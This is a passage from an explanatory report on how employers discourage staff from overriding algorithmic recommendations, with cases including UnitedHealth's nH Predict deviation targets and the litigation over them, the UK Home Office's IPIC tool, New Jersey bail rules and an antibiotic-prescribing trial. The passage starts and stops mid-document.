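Managers may also limit discretion because they want staff to treat similar people alike. In the bail study, estimated release rates ranged from just above 70% for the strictest judges to over 95% for the most lenient, although they heard comparable cases. Following the algorithm would have reduced this variation, but it would not necessarily have been fairer in other respects. About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm did between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Consistency can also be a mistake, as it was when Zalando's managers set one discount for every country.

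Managers also limit discretion to save money. An article on Robohub argues that an improvement to an algorithm can apply to millions of decisions, while a supervisor has to check them one by one, so supervision takes up a growing share of labor costs. Lokad, a supply-chain software company, says manual overrides use up experts' time and recommends building their knowledge into the software instead. Lokad has an obvious interest in this view, but some independent evidence supports it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study at Alibaba, where warehouse workers often rejected the software's choice of box. Researchers improved the recommendations that workers were likely to overrule, without making them harder to reject. This reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

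Employers can also pay less for work that requires less judgment. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) made this argument about factories and offices. The research on algorithms supports it only indirectly. Schechtman and colleagues point out that if advisors' discretion is what helps students, a university can't expand the program just by buying more software; it also has to invest in skilled people. An employer who removes the discretion avoids that expense. The policy may then seem justified, because inexperienced staff have less to contribute. In the vending-machine experiment, a company with only new workers would have gained less from letting them override the algorithm.

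Legal risk can lead organizations to limit staff discretion or to preserve it. A company may find it easier to defend one written rule than thousands of individual judgments, especially if some of those judgments are discriminatory. But Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) lists legal safeguards among the reasons people give for keeping a human involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price conclude in *Humans in the Loop* that the law regularly affects whether organizations keep people in algorithmic decisions or remove them. This makes legal defensibility a plausible motive for restricting overrides, but doesn't show how often managers act on it.

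Finally, a recommendation can take responsibility off the person who follows it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges being less exposed to blame for a defendant who reoffends if they followed a recommendation. Managers can also use an algorithm to deflect blame when workers complain. Newsreel Asia's *Algorithms Now Decide Wages, Work, Punishment in India’s App Economy* describes a study in which workers said managers had refused to intervene, telling them that the algorithm had decided and that they could not override it. Some of the complaints were about suspensions and pay cuts that workers blamed on false accusations or software faults.

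## UnitedHealth's targets for staying close to a predicted length of stay

An employer can let staff depart from an algorithm's predictions but still set a *deviation target*, a performance goal that limits how far their results may differ from those predictions. NaviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for health insurers, set a deviation target for the staff who review whether patients still need to be in a nursing home. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in May 2020 for $2.5 billion.

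NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Private plans must cover the same services, but they can check during the stay whether a patient still qualifies. There are good reasons to check, since for decades some nursing homes kept patients longer than necessary because each extra day brought in money. Most patients would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. The insurer has a financial reason as well. In a 2022 paper, executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs NaviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care.

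### From a prediction to a denial

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated it in a series of articles for the health-news site STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, gives the company's version. Put together, they describe the following steps:

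1. A *care coordinator*, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation. The coordinator also answers questions about daily life, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help they need to reach the toilet.
2. The software looks for similar patients in a database of about 6 million people who received care in the past.
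3. From those patients' records, it estimates how much therapy the new patient will need and how many days they will stay, and it calculates a target discharge date.
4. The coordinator uses the estimate to help choose dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs skilled care.
5. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a *medical director*, a physician who works for NaviHealth. Coordinators may approve care but may not deny it.
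6. The medical director approves more days or issues a denial. After a denial the insurer stops paying, and the patient can appeal.

The software predicted a 16.6-day stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

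UnitedHealth accepts that nH Predict helps to set review dates, but says that coordinators use their clinical judgment to choose the schedule and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the software. Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date predicted. Even if the physician never looks at the prediction, a patient can lose coverage on the day of the review, so moving it from day 17 to day 25 can give the patient another week to recover.

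The estimate comes from an average, so patients who recover more slowly than average will stay longer than predicted, even when the estimate is accurate. It also reflects factors other than medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some past patients left nursing homes because they couldn't pay or had poor insurance. Software that learns from those stays will predict early departures for similar patients, whether or not leaving early was good for them.

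### The 3% and 1% targets

Ross and Herman obtained NaviHealth documents containing the targets. In 2022, coordinators had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected. For 2023, NaviHealth narrowed this to less than 1%. The 1% target appears in one coordinator's performance goals for that year and in a presentation of coordinators' monthly results. The company called the percentage difference a "variance", which here does not mean the statistical measure.

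NaviHealth calculated the percentage across a whole caseload. If nH Predict allots ten patients 10 days each, the 1% target lets them use 101 days in total. If one catches pneumonia and stays for 15 days, the other nine can use at most 86, four fewer than the 90 predicted for them. Under the 3% target, they could use at most 88, two fewer than predicted.

A coordinator could therefore extend one patient's stay but had to make up the days with other patients. This is harsher than the cap on overrides in the vending-machine experiment, where a worker who had used both overrides only had to accept the system's orders for the remaining products. A coordinator who had used up the allowance had a reason to get other patients out earlier than the software predicted.

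One very sick patient can use up a coordinator's 1% allowance for a long time. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told Senate investigators about a patient whom nH Predict expected to leave after 13.2 days but who was prescribed intravenous medicine for another 16. Those 16 days are 1% of 1,600 predicted days, which is about 94 patients at 17 days each. Ross and Herman observed a coordinator who had 27 patients. With that caseload, this one prescription would have used up the entire allowance for about two months.

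Ordinary chance can also put a coordinator over the limit. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, the typical prediction is 17 days, and actual stays vary around it with a standard deviation of 7 days. These are invented figures, because NaviHealth hasn't published the real ones. They give:

| Number of patients | Predicted days | 1% allowance | Typical chance variation in the total | Probability of exceeding the allowance by chance |
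|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 459 | 4.6 days | 36 days | 45% |
| 10,000 | 170,000 | 1,700 days | 700 days | under 1% |

NaviHealth wrote the 1% target into an individual coordinator's goals, but a coordinator with 27 patients who gave each of them exactly the days they needed would miss it almost half the time. A NaviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data. It would be a reasonable check on the company as a whole, where a miss would be a sign that something had changed.

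The change from 3% to 1% may have tightened the target less than it appears. The 2023 goals specified that the figure included "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to the hospital or chooses to recover at home, while the 2022 goals did not mention them. Short stays bring down the total, so a target that counts them is easier to meet. If NaviHealth counted them at their actual length, a coordinator also benefited when a patient relapsed. For example, if a patient predicted to stay ten days went back to the hospital after three, the coordinator's other patients could stay a combined seven days longer without raising the total.

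### Pressure before the physician decides

UnitedHealth argued in its court filing that coordinators' performance metrics are irrelevant to how it denies care, because only medical directors issue denials. However, medical directors review only the cases coordinators refer, and the target gives coordinators a reason to refer more, because approving extra days worsens their figures while a referral may end the stay close to the predicted date.

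Imagine 100 patients who have reached their predicted discharge date. The coordinator believes that 30 of them need to stay longer, and medical directors grant more time in 10% of the cases they see:

| | Coordinator has no target | Coordinator has a target |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator approves more days | 30 | 10 |
| Coordinator refers the case | 70 | 90 |
| Medical director grants more days | 7 | 9 |
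| Patients who stay past the predicted date | 37 | 19 |

The number of patients who stay longer falls by almost half, but the physicians' override rate is 10% in both columns. An auditor who counted only physicians' decisions would conclude that the target had no effect. To see the effect, the auditor would have to count each extension a coordinator approves as an override of the predicted date and find out which patients the coordinator thought should stay.

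Careful physicians would catch some of the 20 extra cases, and their override rate would then rise. Whether NaviHealth's physicians were careful enough is in dispute. In 2021, employees complained that medical directors were cutting off patients who still needed IV antibiotics, even though coordinators had marked them as not ready to leave. In reply to complaints about one physician, a supervisor wrote that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains medical directors to read every document in each case.

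UnitedHealth Group says coordinators can approve more days on their own, but the former coordinators told STAT that they had to ask for extensions and that NaviHealth refused most of their requests. If the former coordinators are right, the company's files should contain a record of those refusals, though not of the extensions that coordinators wanted but never requested.

Coordinators also could not always approve care before a patient entered a nursing home. Until November 2023, NaviHealth made them send certain requests straight to a medical director, including those from most people who already lived in nursing homes and from people whose dementia affected their therapy. A current and a former employee said the medical directors usually denied these requests. NaviHealth disputed this but said it didn't know its denial rates. It said the cases were complex enough to need a physician, and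 that it relaxed the rules because an internal review found coordinators could handle more of them.

Appeals also put coordinators under pressure, because an appeal typically adds several days to a stay. Supervisors cited data to coordinators that appeals had added tens of thousands of days in the first several months of 2023. Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, recalled a supervisor telling her that her patients appealed too often and asking whether she had found out why. NaviHealth says it asks patients why they appeal so that it can resolve the cause.

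### How managers used the target

The documents show that NaviHealth set the targets and measured coordinators against them. The consequences of missing them are less certain, because the evidence comes from former employees. In Ross and Herman's article on the targets, three of them, two speaking anonymously, said that missing the target exposed them to discipline, and possibly dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

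Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the one who gave her name. NaviHealth fired her in spring 2023 after putting her on a performance plan. She said she had missed several goals, including the one for length of stay, and had been late with paperwork because she had too many patients. Her dismissal therefore doesn't show that NaviHealth would have fired her for missing the length-of-stay goal alone.

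UnitedHealth called it false that NaviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". Its spokespeople said that:

- the length-of-stay target was one of several metrics;
- supervisors who saw a coordinator miss it would look into the reasons and would not judge the coordinator on that figure alone;
- the company did not apply the target to the care of any individual patient.

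Even if all of this is true, coordinators could still feel pressure to end stays. A goal can affect how people work even when it is one of several, and employees may want to avoid closer scrutiny from a supervisor. A coordinator could lower the total only by shortening somebody's stay, even though the target set no limit for any individual patient.

It is also hard to tell from the former employees' stories how many of the denials were wrong. Lynch described a 78-year-old man who, after knee surgery, could not yet climb the stairs in his home. A manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom, and its rehabilitation director replied that this would be unsafe. But Lynch also said that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay, so the insurer may have been entitled to stop paying even if she was right that he wasn't ready to go home.

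The target also did not prevent every extension. The coordinators in the 2023 presentation met it early in the year but had gone over it by summer.

Several former employees told STAT that they found nH Predict useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need, but objected to managers treating its estimate as a deadline. One said that after Optum took over, the attitude to the estimate became "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences". More accurate software would not have solved this problem, since even a perfect average is too short for patients who recover slowly. NaviHealth also prepared coordinators to argue with nursing homes. In a training document, it suggested that if a nurse objected that a patient was not safe to leave, they could point to the software's comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the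 aim was to get the nursing home to provide evidence for a longer stay.

### The lawsuits

On November 14, 2023, the day STAT published its article on the targets, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who had fractured his leg and ankle. Potter (2026), a longstanding critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

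The plaintiffs' lawyers allege in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) that UnitedHealth let nH Predict dictate coverage and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from it. UnitedHealth denies that it used the software to deny care.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs argue that it broke that promise by using an algorithm. The judge confirmed in June 2025 that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents, so a win for the plaintiffs would not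 establish that any particular patient needed more days in a nursing home.

UnitedHealth had agreed to hand over the criteria it used to evaluate medical directors, but not those for coordinators. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9 rejected this distinction. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins found documents about coordinators "directly relevant" and ordered UnitedHealth to produce records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined them since November 2017. She required the same records for medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care, but refused the plaintiffs' request for the disciplinary records of all NaviHealth employees.

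The judge left the question of whether nH Predict determined coverage for later in the case, so the order does not mean that she believes the allegations. But the records could help check what the former coordinators told STAT, for instance by showing whether people who missed the target were more likely to be disciplined. UnitedHealth told the court that personnel files do not include managers' notes and may leave out informal reprimands, which are a likely way to pressure staff over the target.

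In the most recent dispute, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on August 10, 2026, asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from claiming damages over a price that a company has filed with its regulator. The defense responds to one of the plaintiffs' theories, described in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members paid more for their insurance than they would have if they had known about nH Predict. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline for new defenses had passed more than a year earlier. Elkins allowed the defense on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

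*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. Under that timetable, the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may since have been extended, because in September Elkins asked both sides to propose extensions to the remaining deadlines.

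Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer and a NaviHealth client, faces a similar class action, *Barrows v. Humana*. The suit includes the family of Susan Hagood, who was 80 when her doctors recommended a long-term acute care hospital in late 2022. Humana would pay only for a nursing home, where she developed sepsis, and it stopped paying after two weeks. Her family appealed and lost. Ross and Herman could not establish whether NaviHealth's rules contributed to the refusal to pay for the hospital. Humana responded to the suit that only physicians issue its denials and that they consider each patient's needs. Like UnitedHealth's similar defense, this leaves unexplained what happens before a case reaches the physician.

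### Denial rates and the "90% error rate"

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. Riebel and colleagues cite its finding that UnitedHealth denied 8.7% of claims for such care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase came after naviHealth started working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019.

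These figures don't measure how much of the rise was due to nH Predict, let alone to the deviation targets. The pandemic and the takeover of NaviHealth happened in the same three years. The figures cover all care after a hospital stay, including rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it has never used nH Predict. The Senate staff also described other tools, among them a model for automatic authorizations. The figures end in 2022, before the 1% target took effect.

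The best-known number about nH Predict is its supposed "90% error rate". Potter explains that it comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, so only 0.18% of denials would be reversed.

The error rate for all 100,000 denials depends on how many of the 99,800 unchallenged ones were wrong. If none were, the overall rate would be 0.18%. If one in ten was wrong, it would be about 10%, and if half were, about 50%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can, so the true rate could still be far above 0.18%.

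The 0.2% figure is doubtful for nursing-home care. Ross and Herman report that patients across all Medicare Advantage plans filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage in 2022. If patients appealed 0.2% of these decisions, insurers would have ended coverage about 113 million times that year, in a program with roughly 31 million members.

Potter also cites 2023 industry figures on prior authorization, which requires an insurer to approve care in advance. Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed at least 9.6% of all denials. This is a more useful minimum than 0.18%, but it covers every insurer and every kind of treatment, so it isn't an estimate for nH Predict either.

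Counting reversals is also an unreliable way to measure how many denials were wrong. An appeal can succeed because the patient has new evidence, even though the denial may have been reasonable when the physician made it. An appeal can also fail at one level and succeed at the next. When UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, both the insurer and an outside reviewer upheld the denial before a judge ordered the insurer to pay for her whole stay. If her daughter had given up after two rounds, the denial would have counted as correct.

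Some patients go through several denials in a single stay. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 but lost his coverage when he lost a third, which came only days after the second. One former coordinator said a supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that NaviHealth could start another review. NaviHealth replied that there can be good reasons for a new denial, for example if a wheelchair ramp the patient was waiting for has been installed, and that it sometimes disagrees with the outside reviewer.

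nH Predict predicts a number of days, so even a reliable error rate for denials would not measure how often the software is wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the time patients actually needed, including patients who never received a denial. NaviHealth has not published such a study, and the plaintiffs won't be able to do one with the software's own data because the March 2026 order lets UnitedHealth withhold them.

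## Explanations required only from those who disagree

An organization can discourage overrides without setting any target. It can use *one-sided justification*, a rule that requires reviewers to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Polish job centers had such a rule for changing a profile.

Overriding the algorithm takes more work under this rule because the reviewer has to explain the objection. The model above represents this extra work as the fixed cost c.

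A required explanation also leaves a record that a supervisor, an auditor or a court can read. The record may not harm the reviewer if the case turns out well, but if it turns out badly, the record proves that the reviewer saw the software's advice and set it aside. This potential harm is closer to Δ, the extra loss from an error made against a recommendation.

An organization can impose either burden without the other. For example, it can create a record without adding work by automatically logging the name of everyone who overrides. A compulsory comment box that nobody can read afterwards adds work but leaves no usable record. Replacing the box with a short menu of reasons would save time, but it wouldn't reassure someone who is worried about the record. A record can also protect reviewers, because someone who wrote down a good reason at the time is easier to defend than someone who has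 to reconstruct it a year later. How much the record discourages overrides therefore depends largely on whether reviewers expect it to be read fairly.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what immigration enforcement staff should do next. Its "business rules" include or exclude people who meet certain conditions, and the software lists the resulting cases in order of priority. Managers can narrow the list. Staff then accept or reject each recommendation.

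Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* reports that caseworkers using IPIC must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The campaign group relied on a year of freedom-of-information requests and on documents that lawyers and other groups had obtained. Robert Booth described the process in *The Guardian* in November 2024, based on the training manuals. To reject a recommendation about returning someone to their home country, an official had to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons. To accept it, the official clicked a button marked "accept" and confirmed that other Home Office systems were up to date. The Home Office declined to comment when the newspaper asked whether this encouraged officials to accept recommendations.

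Rejecting a recommendation may not take more work overall than accepting one. The Home Office says that staff who accept a recommendation still have to enter the action in the main casework systems. Rejecting is quicker if the explanation takes less time to write than the action takes to enter. But only officials who reject a recommendation have to record reasons that someone could later criticize.

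Caseworkers also have more time to revise a rejection than an acceptance, which Privacy International lists among the "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny. Officials may reject more readily, though, if they know they have time to reconsider. But the longer window also gives them or a manager more opportunity to turn a rejection into an acceptance, while a hasty acceptance becomes final sooner.

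The Home Office set out its position during a dispute over how much of the IPIC documentation it had to release. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the department said that:

- "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects";
- its user guides encourage staff to reject a recommendation if the action is not appropriate;
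- a person reviews every recommendation where the resulting decision would affect an irregular migrant;
- IPIC recommends which cases to prioritize, not whether to grant an application or bail.

If the statement about targets is correct, IPIC staff do not face the kind of pressure that NaviHealth put on its coordinators. But requiring explanations only from staff who disagree can have an effect even without a target, as it apparently did in the Polish job centers. Encouragement in a user guide may help, although having to explain each rejection works against it. The best evidence would be the share of recommendations that staff reject, along with a check of whether they agreed with the ones they accepted.

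The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's account and ruled in November 2024 that the department could keep the remaining passages secret, because people might use them to avoid enforcement. The Commissioner did not assess whether caseworkers' reviews were thorough, and the requester continued to dispute how widely the department used the tool.

On August 18, 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint with the same regulator, this time under data-protection law. It argued that requiring explanations only from staff who disagree makes the processing unfair, and that human review is inadequate, so some decisions may in effect be fully automated. It asked the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using IPIC and a second tool, or at least make them comply with the law. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration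 operations*, reports no decision.

The second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, helps staff review whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Staff can accept or reject its recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or to switch the person to a device that isn't attached to the body. The tool can also generate a "harm score" that sets the minimum time before someone may switch. Privacy International argues that no person meaningfully decides that score. If so, staff lack the power to override it, and changing who has to write explanations would not give them that power.

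### New Jersey's rule for judges

New Jersey also requires judges to explain why they depart from an algorithm's recommendation, but other parts of its bail law make this requirement less one-sided. The state largely replaced money bail in January 2017. Court staff use a formula called the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors such as age and past convictions. A table then converts the scores and the current charge into a recommendation, ranging from release without conditions to no release, with several levels of monitoring in between.

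Under section 2A:162-23 of the state's statutes, a judge whose release order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" must explain why in the release document. A judge must therefore give a written explanation for ordering either more or less monitoring than the table recommends, but not for following the recommendation on release.

Detention is different. A judge may detain a defendant only after a prosecutor asks for it and a hearing takes place, and must then give written reasons whatever the assessment recommended. Put together, the rules look like this:

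| Recommendation | Judge's order | Written explanation required? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release on the recommended conditions | No |
| Release | Release on different conditions | Yes |
| Release | Detention | Yes |
| No release | Release | Yes |
| No release | Detention | Yes |

In New Jersey, judges can decide without giving an explanation only when they release a defendant as the software recommends. This suits a law that presumes most defendants should go free before trial. With IPIC, an official can accept a recommendation to pursue someone's return without explaining it in the tool, and must write an explanation to reject it. Both rules favor acceptance, but a New Jersey judge who agrees with a recommendation to jail someone must still explain the decision.

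Researchers cannot tell from the state's published totals how the rule affects judges. The New Jersey courts reported that in 2017 judges detained 8,043 of the 44,319 defendants who were eligible for detention, or 18%. Some of those orders followed a recommendation against release, so 18% is not the override rate. To calculate that rate, researchers would have to match each order with the recommendation in that case. To estimate how many overrides the rule prevented, they would also need figures from before the rule or from a similar court without it.

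Kentucky offers some evidence that a duty to explain can be too light to change much. A 2011 law there made release without money bail the default for defendants whom an assessment rated as low or moderate risk, and required judges to give a reason for departing from that default. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that bail decisions changed substantially when the law took effect, but that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Explaining takes little effort for experienced judges who can meet the requirement in a few words, and they may not worry much about who reads the record.

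### A trial in which explanations helped

The best evidence for one-sided justification comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and influenza, although antibiotics do not work against the viruses that usually cause them. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce this in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. They randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three for 18 months:

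- *Accountable justification.* When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, the software asked for a written reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record read "no justification given". A clinician who canceled the order did not have to write anything.
- *Suggested alternatives.* The software offered other treatments, such as cough medicine, but did not ask for a reason.
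- *Peer comparison.* Clinicians received monthly emails telling them whether they were among the practice group's "top performers", those who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

The recommendation here was a medical guideline rather than a prediction about the individual patient, but the structure is the same. The default was no antibiotic, and only the clinician who departed from it had to explain. Prescribing rates for illnesses that did not call for antibiotics changed as follows:

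| Intervention | Start | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even in practices with no intervention, perhaps because all the clinicians had been trained on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. The fall was 7 points larger with accountable justification (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 9.1). Suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect, but this is only weak evidence that the request for a reason mattered more than the interruption, because the estimated effect of the alternatives was 5 points.

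The effort of typing probably does not explain the result either, because clinicians could leave the box empty. If they did, an embarrassing line appeared in the patient's record. The trial did not test the two burdens separately, but its design made the record the greater burden.

The prompt improved decisions because the default was sound and most of the overrides were not. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 of these patients did need an antibiotic (an invented figure). If prescribing in the justification practices had fallen only as much as in those with no intervention, it would have reached 12.2%, or 122 prescriptions per 1,000 patients. In the case least favorable to the prompt, those 122 would have included all 20 patients who needed an antibiotic, leaving 102 unnecessary prescriptions. The 52 prescriptions written with the prompt would all have been unnecessary, and all 20 patients would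 have gone without, for a total of 72 errors. The prompt reduces errors even in this case, though it could still do more harm than good if missing a needed antibiotic were over 2.5 times as bad as prescribing an unnecessary one.

Meeker and colleagues looked for such harm by counting patients who came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was about 1.4% in practices that combined accountable justification with peer comparison, compared with 0.4% in practices with no intervention. The number of patients is small, but the difference is a reminder that discouraging a choice that is usually wrong also affects the people for whom it would be right.

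The benefit faded once the prompts stopped. In a 2017 follow-up, Linder, Meeker and colleagues found that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next 12 months in the justification practices, while it fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in practices that had received no intervention. The earlier improvement apparently came more from clinicians having to explain themselves than from their learning to prescribe differently.

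### What the organization learns from the explanations

A manager could argue that requiring explanations only for overrides deters careless ones, as the antibiotic trial showed, and that the explanations can help developers repair the software. If twenty caseworkers write that they rejected a recommendation because an address was out of date, the developers know what to fix, which they could not learn from a count of rejections alone.

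Requiring an explanation works best as a deterrent on reviewers who have no good reason to disagree and realize this when asked to write one. It does little to stop an overconfident reviewer, who will find a reason easily. It may also stop a reviewer with a sound objection that is hard to put into words, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse.

Having to explain a decision does not always make people think harder about it. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most self-critical when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they do not know. When people know the other person's opinion, they tend to adopt it. If only those who disagree must explain themselves, reviewers can easily guess that the organization would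 prefer them to accept the recommendation. This does no harm when the organization is right, as it was about antibiotics for colds, but the rule also pushes reviewers to accept poor recommendations.

The explanations also show developers only some of the software's errors, because they come only from people who noticed an error and thought it worth reporting. In the worked example, with a cost of overriding of 6, developers would receive explanations for 36 of the 118 errors, along with four mistaken objections. The other 82 errors would look like correct decisions. If the developers then trained a new version to match the final decisions, the training data would include those 82 errors as correct answers. With no cost of overriding, it would include 46.

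The more serious objection is that officials can accept a recommendation without showing that they examined the case. If they leave no explanation, nobody can tell from the record whether they read the file carefully or not at all. The Home Office says that it checks its data and business rules once a year using a random sample. This check could find a rule that picks out the wrong people, but the department would have to ask officials whether they had looked at the files before clicking "accept". Someone who wants to challenge an accepted recommendation may also have no recorded reasons to dispute.

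### Explaining both choices, or a sample of them

The obvious remedy is to require reasons for acceptances as well as overrides. Overriding then takes no extra writing compared with accepting, although the total work goes up. Random sampling takes less work. The software reveals whether a case needs an explanation only after the reviewer has decided, and acceptances and overrides are equally likely to be selected.

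In the worked example, suppose that an explanation takes three minutes, that this work is the whole cost of 6, and that reviewers otherwise decide as before:

| Rule | Explanations per 1,000 cases | Time | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Overrides only | 40 | 2 hours | 86 |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 50 hours | 74 |
| Random 5% of all decisions | 50 | 2.5 hours | 74 |

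Sampling takes about as long as the one-sided rule and does not discourage the 60 worthwhile overrides. Reviewers who know they might have to defend either choice could also pay closer attention and make fewer errors, but the table does not include this benefit.

Fifty hours of writing, however, would probably produce a lot of copied sentences. A reviewer can quickly write "I agree with the assessment" without having examined the case. A useful explanation of an acceptance would have to mention something specific to the case, such as a document the reviewer checked or a fact that could have supported a different assessment.

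A 5% sample would include about 45 acceptances, of which only two or three would be wrong. An organization can improve on this by sampling more of the cases where mistakes are likely or serious, such as those close to the software's cutoff or those that could lead to detention. It should choose these cases by features it knows before the reviewer decides. If it examined every override but only 5% of acceptances, the reviewer would again have a reason to accept.

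US federal judges must state their reasons for every sentence, but if the sentence falls outside the range in the federal sentencing guidelines, they must also give specific reasons in writing. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court said that a judge who simply applies the guidelines will not necessarily need to explain at length. Departing from the guidelines therefore takes more effort than following them.

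Requiring explanations for acceptances as well as overrides also leaves reviewers with some worry about the record, because a supervisor may read an explanation for an override more suspiciously. For sampled cases, the organization could give the auditor the file, the decision and the reasons but hide the software's recommendation. The auditor would then judge whether the reasons supported the decision without knowing whether the reviewer had agreed with the software.

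## Performance targets that reward speed

Reviewers need time to override a decision, because they may have to read the file closely, phone someone to check a fact, and write an explanation. They have less time for this work if they must meet a *throughput target*, a goal for the number of cases they handle in a given period. Such a target can limit how many overrides are possible even if the manager who sets it never mentions them.

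Suppose that accepting a recommendation takes 2 minutes, overriding it takes 20, and the working day has 480 minutes. A reviewer who handles N cases and overrides k of them needs 2N + 18k minutes, so

k ≤ (480 − 2N) / 18

| Daily quota | Most overrides possible | Highest possible override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 13 | 11% |
| 160 | 8 | 5% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 240 | 0 | 0% |

A reviewer who disagrees with 10% of recommendations has time to override all 12 they disagree with at a quota of 120. At a quota of 200, the same reviewer disagrees with 20 but has time to override only 4, and so accepts 16 that seem wrong. This limit resembles the cap in the vending-machine experiment, except that nobody chose it or considered whether 4 overrides were enough.

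The table probably understates the effect, because it assumes that reviewers notice their disagreements within the two minutes. A reviewer with 200 cases a day, like a Polish counselor with four minutes for an interview, may not have time to examine a case closely enough to disagree. A heavy caseload, like those of NaviHealth's coordinators, can have the same effect without a formal quota.

### Why workers neglect what nobody measures

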